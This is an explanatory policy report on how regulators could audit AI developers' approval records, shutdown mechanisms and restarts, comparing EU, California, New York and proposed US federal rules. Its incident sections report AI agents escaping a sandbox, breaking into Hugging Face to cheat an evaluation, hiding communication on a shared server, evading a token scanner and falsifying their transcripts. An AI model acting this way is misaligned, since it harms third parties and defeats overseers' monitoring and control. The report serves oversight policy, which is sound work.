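# Regulator audits of AI clearance records, shutdown mechanisms and restarts

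## What there is to audit: approvals, shutdowns and restarts

A regulator audit of an AI developer is a public authority's check on how that developer approves, stops and restarts its systems. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (each law sets its own threshold for who counts). Before such a company trains a model further, lets its staff use it or offers it to the public, somebody approves the step. If the model misbehaves, somebody has to be able to stop it, and somebody then decides whether it may run again. A regulator would need to read the approval records, test the means of stopping and watch the restart as it happens. No known law grants all three of those powers. Some parts of them are in force, others exist only in bills, and for the rest the closest precedents come from other industries.

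### The basic terms

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model does better at its tasks. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and a developer may hold many of them. Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. Internal use is when the company's own staff run the model, for instance to write code, whether or not it is ever released to the public. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a browser or a command line, and one model can run as thousands of agents at once.

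Evaluations, audits and inspections are easily confused. An evaluation measures what a model can do. ExploitGym, for example, gives a model 898 tasks in which it must find and exploit weaknesses in software. An audit compares what a company did with a standard. If the rules require ExploitGym before release, the auditor checks whether staff ran it on the released version and whether anybody acted on the result. A company's approval procedure can therefore fail an audit even if its model does well in every evaluation. An inspection is a public official's own examination of premises, records or systems.

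An auditor may judge a company against a statute or the company's own policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). An auditor could check OpenAI's conduct against this framework.

Who does the checking matters as much. A regulator is the public body that a law designates to check compliance and impose penalties. A private auditor's access depends on a contract, a license or the company's goodwill. California's SB 813 concerns a type in between, the independent verification organization, which is a private auditor that the state licenses or recognizes. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* followed the bill's progress in September.

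### One model, from clearance to restart

OpenAI has described most of the steps a model would go through, so its practice serves as the example here, though other developers may arrange things differently. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. "Clearance", a working term rather than a legal one, means a recorded decision from such a review that a system may go on to further training, internal use, release, or a restart after a halt.

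Heron may need its first clearance while it is still in training. In September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company called this an aspiration. Two months later, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. An auditor would want to see how much argument and evidence the approved safety cases contain.

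Suppose the research team now wants engineers across the company to use Heron. A useful clearance record for that decision would identify the exact checkpoint and include the evaluation results, the known failures and the conditions of use: which staff get access, which safeguards must be on and who monitors use. It would also name the people who decided and include any objections they overrode. The company should record refusals too, because a regulator who sees only approvals can't tell whether the reviewers ever turn anything down.

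Decisions to release a model involve more senior people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. But leadership can still overrule the advisers closest to the risk, so an auditor would do well to start with the cases in which it did.

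When monitoring software later flags something Heron has done, the decision passes from company leaders to whoever is on call. A log records when the alert came, what triggered it, who responded and what they concluded. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a real alert from September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

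Heron's responders cannot establish that, so they order a halt, which can mean stopping its training, internal use or public service. The shutdown mechanism, which the press often calls a kill switch, is the technical or organizational means of doing so. A good record would state what stopped, when, on whose order, and which copies are still running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider adds that the system gives each research job its own identifier, which should make it possible to list afterwards exactly which jobs stopped.

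The last clearance is the approval to restart. Its record should state the cause of the problem, the repair, the test of the repair and the conditions under which Heron may run. Who signs it is the least settled point in the sequence. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists "approving restoration" among the decisions for which the company still had to clarify who has the right to decide.

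OpenAI had by then taken one real model through most of this life cycle. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks, which OpenAI staff used under monitoring. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and submitted the results to a public GitHub page. On another task, it split an access token in two to get it past a scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

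This procedure is sensible, and more than many would have done. But the company that wanted its model back also chose which situations to replay and graded the misses. One miss it graded "low-severity" was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, and that failed only because it timed out. Another grader might have rated that miss differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

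Checks on such decisions became urgent in July 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did it to cheat on an evaluation. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

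OpenAI later published the dates. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the server failed under the agents' traffic. Responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the security holes they knew of and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were on the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

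The break-in at Hugging Face followed between July 11 and 13. By then about 1,200 agents had found a new message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside research group that OpenAI invited in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had reported it to the police before knowing whose models were responsible. Booth judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alert about its own infrastructure.

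OpenAI first stopped the active ExploitGym runs. By July 23, staff reported that every workload involving the research model's family was shut down, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and inference related to the model.

Within days, on July 23, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training that summer and again in September. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but no court is known to have ruled on that claim.

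### Three questions for a regulator

A regulator has to be able to determine for itself whether an approval was sound, whether a shutdown mechanism would work, and whether it is safe to restart. The July events are the best evidence that it cannot simply ask the company.

A regulator might well have approved the sandbox too, since OpenAI had tested and validated it and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. However, OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor with lists of workloads and monitors could have spotted the missing monitoring without knowing about the flaws.

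On July 28 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. A day later it identified another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too, six days after staff had reported the whole family stopped. The staff may have reported honestly, since they can only report on the copies they know about. A real test of a shutdown therefore includes a search for copies that are not on the company's list.

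The decision to resume on July 7 went wrong in a similar way. The leaders handling the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen agents using one in May. They repaired only the immediate fault. On July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since its long-running model returned to staff use. That same day, its responders were linking the Hugging Face break-in to other agents, in evaluation runs without those monitors. The statement may have been true of the model it described, but a reader outside the company could not have known how little of the company's research it covered.

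Cost, like ignorance, makes an early end to a halt more likely. OpenAI says the work that followed the incident caused significant cost and delays to its research, and the people who bear such costs also decide when a halt is over.

The company's word still has some value, since most of what the public knows about the incident, including the embarrassing advice of June 27, comes from OpenAI's own report. But nobody outside has verified that report in full. METR had six days on site over three visits, and OpenAI set the dates in scope. OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, and METR did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. It admits that not wanting to deter other developers from inviting investigators affected its judgment calls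 in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

The four outside groups that OpenAI admitted in November have wider access to models and data, but their access to employees is limited. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, one group must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. A critic of the program also said that none of the groups can read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

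Legal power to demand the files would remove those limits, but AI agents could still falsify their own transcripts, a problem that auditors of banks or factories rarely face. The agents in July worked out how to make their transcripts display a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An inspector would need to check such a log against a second source that the agents could not access.

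## Powers of inspection in current laws and pending bills

No known law or bill gives a regulator the right to be present when a developer restarts a system it has halted. Lawmakers have done much more about records, although they tend to give access to private auditors rather than to officials. Only one known plan includes regular tests of shutdown mechanisms. California published it as a set of recommendations in November 2026, and legislators there have not yet had the chance to turn them into a bill.

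### The powers a full audit needs

To check approvals, shutdowns and restarts for itself, a regulator would need to be able to:

- compel the company to hand over records, including refusals, overrides and the raw logs beneath a summary
- enter its offices, control rooms and data centers
- question its staff under oath
- run tests, or order the company to run them
- get notice of a restart in time to attend
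- order corrections
- impose penalties

Some of these powers make up for gaps in others. For example, the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, so a regulator that demanded their files would have received an honest record that lacked this crucial fact. Interviews with engineers on several teams would have been more likely to reveal it. But interviews are weak evidence that a shutdown mechanism works, since the engineers may never have tried it at full scale.

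A legislature can also give some of these powers to a private auditor instead of the regulator. Auditors can read files, interview people and run tests as well as officials can, and often better. But the regulator then learns only about what the auditor chose to examine. If the auditor never opens the file on a refused release, the regulator may not know that the file exists.

### Laws already enacted

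The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission, working mostly through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can request corrections, restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

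"Any other information" is broad enough to cover the clearance records needed for an audit of approvals, as long as the Commission can connect its request to a duty in the Act. Shutdown mechanisms are harder to audit because Article 92 concerns evaluations of the model, and these mechanisms mostly consist of things around the model, such as job schedulers, access controls and people on call. The Commission could request the results of a company's own drills, but its power to order a drill is doubtful.

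These articles also give no right to enter premises or take testimony under oath. The omission was probably deliberate, because the EU's Digital Services Act does let the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The articles do not require notice of a restart either, and the AI Act mostly does not cover research on models that have not reached the market. The model that carried out most of the July attack had not reached the market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would delay the rules for high-risk systems but not these powers.

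California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies on disclosure. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and a kill switch. Under SB 53, large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they must report incidents within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The act also provides for assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

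The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) present incident reports as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". But Cal OES receives the company's own account of events, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect. A badly reasoned approval that has not yet hurt anybody would not appear in an incident report.

The attorney general is better placed. His office enforces SB 53's civil penalty for noncompliance (Governor of California, 2025), which can reach $1 million per violation. A company violates the law if it breaks its own published framework, so one that promised a safety review and skipped it could face a penalty. California's Government Code also lets heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena records and witnesses when they investigate breaches of the law. Combined with SB 53, this power comes fairly close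 to allowing an audit of clearance records. However, somebody has to suspect a violation first, and nobody gains a right to test a shutdown mechanism.

Newsom has since signed two laws about auditors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The same announcement lists mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal, which suggests neither law requires developers to give auditors access.

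New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CalMatters describes the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state, and the similarity between the laws supports this view.

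### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would give officials themselves more power to investigate than any other American AI text discussed so far. It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary could administer oaths, subpoena testimony and documents, and investigate within the United States and, where the law allows, abroad.

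A company that violates the act could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day if it violates the part on emergency orders. The Secretary could impose these penalties after notice and a hearing, without first winning a lawsuit, or could refer the case to the Attorney General for a civil action.

The Secretary would issue an emergency order after determining that a serious incident has occurred, for example that a model sabotaged an instruction to shut it down. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a running system sends automatically about its own operation), notify users as far as it can, and then confirm to the Secretary that it has obeyed. The Secretary's duty to verify compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" would begin only after that confirmation.

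So the duty to inspect begins after the company confirms that it has obeyed. A company that delays its confirmation also delays the mandatory inspection, although it risks $20 million a day and a subpoena in the meantime. The timing is otherwise good, because a search for forgotten copies is most useful just after a company says it has finished. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that the research model's whole family had stopped, but they had missed a checkpoint. Under this bill, a report like that in response to an order would have required an inspection.

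Such an inspection cannot establish whether the shutdown mechanism would have worked a month earlier. In normal times the company must "maintain a technical capability" to stop its models and cut off users, but the bill does not expressly require the company or CISA to test this capability. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down models within 180 days.

CISA might still be able to require routine shutdown tests. It would issue binding rules on shutdown capability every year, and could argue that maintaining that capability requires testing it. It could also subpoena the records of any tests the company had run. A company's lawyers would reply that Congress mentioned on-site inspection only for checking compliance with an order, so it meant to exclude it in other cases. That argument is reasonable, but the bill's sponsors could resolve the dispute by adding one sentence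 authorizing routine tests.

The Secretary's access to records would be similarly limited, because the Secretary could use subpoenas only "with respect to this section", which deals with shutdown capability and incidents. After an incident, investigators could presumably work backward to the people who approved the model. But the Secretary apparently could not routinely review release decisions when there had been no incident and there was no doubt about the shutdown mechanism.

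The bill also forgives "a technical defect that results in a violation" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. On a plain reading, this covers a kill switch that fails, which is what an audit would be looking for, though the drafters may have had paperwork in mind. Thirty days of fines at the ordinary maximum would come to $60 million. There is a decent case for leniency, since a company that expects a fine for every failed test has a reason not to test. But the sponsors should make clear which kind of defect they mean.

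The bill would let the Secretary order a model shut down, but it has no provisions on restarting one.

### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of oversight but leave most of the checking to private auditors.

Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to release a model or use it internally. Those decisions amount to clearances, so an auditor would have good grounds to request the clearance records. The company must grant timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems that the auditor reasonably needs. But it may also forbid note-taking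 and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises, so an auditor who has to compare hundreds of log entries will be working from memory and will miss things.

The largest developers would also need an IVO, whose job would be harder than the compliance auditor's because it would have to judge whether the framework, monitoring and repairs are good enough for both internal use and release. The company could impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. METR had weaker terms when it investigated the July incident.

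The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, but only to reproduce an earlier finding, check whether the company has made recommended repairs, or monitor a significant change in risk, such as after a critical safety incident. This power is the bill's best tool for all three kinds of audit. The Under Secretary could use it to have an IVO examine a shutdown mechanism or follow a restart. The IVO already has access to systems for ongoing monitoring, so it might well be able to watch a restart live. But the bill does not require anyone to announce a restart, and the Under Secretary would receive a report rather than observe in person.

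The bill would give officials little direct access to developers. It contains no power to subpoena a developer's records, enter its premises or question its staff under oath. Its rules on the annual compliance audit are also unclear. One provision gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted report on request, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, they seem to give the Under Secretary the full report and the Attorney General only the redacted one. The rules for IVO assessments are clearer. Both officials may request the unredacted report and its supporting material, but neither could easily demand a file that the IVO had never looked at.

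Developers that violate these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. However, the IVO section's list of punishable violations leaves out the duties to keep assessment records for five years and to give officials the unredacted material. It does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which places no duty on developers, so the list may cite the wrong subsection letter. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction to enforce the omitted duties.

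An IVO can recommend corrections, and the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill leaves the question of when corrective action becomes mandatory to later regulations.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill doesn't require verification that the company has obeyed. The Under Secretary could check by ordering an extra assessment, but only for the largest developers, so Commerce might have to rely on smaller companies' own statements that they have complied.

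### Where the two bills collide

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the President, could suspend or restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Another law could authorize such an action only if it expressly referred to the section on those orders, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A developer could go to court to challenge any order issued outside that section, and the order would be unenforceable.

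Whether a Homeland Security order stood would depend on the reasons the Secretary gave for it. Suppose a model had caused 12 deaths. A Kill Switch order requires only 10, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries. An order based on the 12 deaths would probably stand, because it would not depend on any imminent catastrophe. Suppose instead that a model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking hospital networks. The Secretary would naturally justify a shutdown by the deaths still to come, but the FRONTIER Act reserves that ground for Commerce. Homeland Security's orders would therefore be most open to challenge in the worst emergencies.

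Homeland Security's duty to verify arises only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order, so a company that contested the order could also contest the inspection. If the order were overturned, the inspection might be too.

If the Kill Switch Act passed second, its supporters could argue that one Congress cannot bind the next, but they would have to win that argument while the model was still running. Adding a reference to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section now would be far simpler. The same amendment could also have CISA verify Commerce's orders, a check the FRONTIER Act lacks.

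### California's plan

California's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", goes further on testing than either federal bill. According to the governor's summary, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Governor Newsom requested the report in a September executive order, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

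According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the plan would give auditors sufficient access to models and have them send regulators unredacted findings. That avoids the FRONTIER Act's confusion over who sees what. However, regulators would still need the underlying log to check the auditors' conclusions.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers and their cloud providers would draw up containment protocols for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically to make sure that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The Kill Switch Act lacks such routine testing. Involving the cloud providers is sensible because a developer that rents its computers may not be able to switch all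 of them off alone.

The state could order a shutdown itself if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The developer would have the first responsibility for containing the danger, and the state would step in if the company could not or would not do so. An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance. Al Bayan adds that, according to the report, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

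An investigation of that kind could establish why a shutdown was necessary, but it would come too late to stop a bad restart unless Cal OES began investigating before it lifted the order.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several smaller recommendations that would also help an auditor. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would be 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. At a state Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR explained the need for this by describing auditors as "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships"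 with the labs.

None of this is binding yet, and California has no power to order such a shutdown. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

The FRONTIER Act could undo much of the plan. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the word "new" would spare existing laws such as SB 53. The bill would partly offset this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties. But it defines auditing as an assessment by anyone other than the developer, so California would probably lose its independent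 shutdown tests.

The state's emergency power might survive, because shutdown orders are not among the three areas and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. California could then have the power to order a shutdown but not to check beforehand whether the company can carry one out.

Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only through a court order. This protects companies against a rash or political shutdown, which is a reasonable concern. But officials would have to gather evidence before they could act, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. A law that requires a court order first therefore needs stronger powers of access than one that lets officials issue the order first, with a hearing afterwards.

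### The texts compared

The table separates enacted laws from pending bills and recommendations. "None known" means that no such provision has come to light.

| Legal text and status | Records | Shutdown tests | Live observation of restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 (enforceable since August 2026) | Commission can demand documents and information | Commission can evaluate the model; no express power to order a shutdown drill | No provision |
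| California SB 53 (in force) | Published frameworks, incident reports and risk assessments; subpoenas under general state law | No provision | No provision |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed in 2026) | Rules for auditors; no known duty to admit one | None known | None known |
| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | Published safety protocols and incident reports | None known | None known |
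| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Similar to SB 53 | None known | None known |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Subpoenas concerning shutdown capability and incidents | Inspection after a company confirms it has obeyed an order; no express routine tests | No provision |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Wide access for auditors and IVOs; officials mostly see reports and supporting material | Possible within an IVO assessment; no express duty | No right to attend; an IVO might follow a restart if officials order an extra assessment |
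| California report (recommendations) | Unredacted findings from auditors | Periodic independent tests | None known; Cal OES investigates after each order |

Incident reports are a poor substitute for what is missing from the last column. OpenAI discovered the hijacked server on July 4 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. If the law had counted the hijacking as a reportable incident, the 15-day deadline in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 19, 12 days after the restart and about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. The 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act would have expired on the day of the restart. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have left a regulator about one day before the restart to read the report, find an expert and get to the site.

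A company that reports promptly still need not say when it plans to resume. Requiring a separate notice of restart, with a minimum period between the notice and the first run, would solve this. No known law or bill contains such a requirement, although a regulator could come close with existing or proposed powers. The Commission could request restart plans under Article 91 if it can link them to a provider's duties. The Secretary of Commerce would have to state in each emergency order what a company must do to have it lifted, and could make a restart with an inspector present one of those conditions.

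Neither federal bill appears to have passed the House or the Senate, and both will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could add the missing cross-reference when they do.

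## Which companies, systems and events an audit covers

An inspector can use their powers only on the companies and models that a law covers. Lawmakers must decide which developers face an audit, which of their activities it includes (training, internal use, public service), which events trigger one, and how detailed it is. The two federal bills differ on these points, and each would leave out cases that its sponsors presumably want to cover.

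### Thresholds for developers

Both bills use a measure of computing and a measure of money to decide which companies they cover. The Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would cover a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, at the market price of cloud services. The company must also supply the technology to third parties, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

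The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion additions and multiplications), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer, but whether it needs an auditor depends on its finances.

| Bill and tier | Computing | Money | Regular audit |
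|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million at market price | At least $500 million a year from the technology | None |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Same | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Same | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Yearly compliance audit, plus an IVO report at least every six months |

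Converting dollars to operations allows a rough comparison of the two computing thresholds. If an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the rent fell to $1.50, the same money would buy twice as many operations, and the two thresholds would be nearly equal. The Kill Switch Act does not specify whether to use the market price at the time of training or the price when the Secretary of Homeland Security checks. If the price at the time of the check applies, an old model could drop out of coverage just because chips got cheaper. However, the Secretary would update the definitions every year and could fix this by rule.

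The Kill Switch Act would not cover a startup that has raised $5 billion and spent $3 billion of it on a model above 10^26 operations, but has no customers or revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the startup would be a frontier developer, so it would have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its work in an emergency. But it would not count as a large frontier developer without $50 million in revenue, so it would not need a safety framework, a yearly auditor or an IVO, even if its staff were running one of the world's most capable models internally.

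Revenue tests exist to spare small firms, which is reasonable. The sponsors could drop the revenue condition from the lower tier without burdening such firms, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years is not small.

The FRONTIER Act adds up the gross revenue of all affiliates, so if a lab belongs to a big corporation, all of the parent company's sales would count, including sales unrelated to AI. The Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the technology, and has no rule for splitting the income from a product in which the model is one of many parts.

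### Capable models below the threshold

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so these models would stay below the FRONTIER Act's threshold even under its broad way of counting operations. The largest Claude models could still exceed the threshold, since the disclosure covers only most of the models.

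If even one does, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and almost certainly a very large one. But the act's duties mostly apply to frontier models, not to everything a frontier developer makes. The safety framework must cover "each frontier model", and incident reports and emergency orders also concern frontier models. An auditor at Anthropic could therefore have no clear right to examine the records of most of the models the company released this year.

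Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that 10^26 alone could miss capable models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than most companies' requests about their own regulation.

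The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute to identify models with systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, warned that regulators must either cope with a growing number of models or keep raising the threshold. More models therefore exceed any fixed threshold each year, while better algorithms let developers get more capability from models below it.

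The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these problems. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Oddly, under the bill the Under Secretary must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. An Under Secretary who concluded that 10^26 was too high could only ask Congress to change it.

The amount of computing used to train a model has also become a poorer guide to what the model can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) accounted for 90–99% of that computing, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now gain much of a model's capability by other means, such as distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Current rules often don't count the computing used for these methods.

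OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the data but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI.

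Capability tests are awkward as a legal threshold because somebody must run them before anyone knows whether the law applies. A developer can estimate in advance how much computing a training run will use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using computing as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, and this still seems right if the filter selects companies instead of models. A company's spending or computing would determine whether it needs an auditor. The auditor could then look at every model the company trains or runs that exceeds a much lower computing threshold, such as 10^25 operations, and choose the most capable for close attention.

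### Training, internal use and public service

The two bills also differ on what a covered company must open to inspection. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit covers decisions about release and internal use, because the safety framework must describe them. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The framework does not have to describe decisions to continue training, although an emergency order could stop training.

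The act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. This exclusion makes sense for a handful of expert testers, but a developer might stretch it to cover an early-access program with hundreds of corporate partners, and so delay the public report that a release requires.

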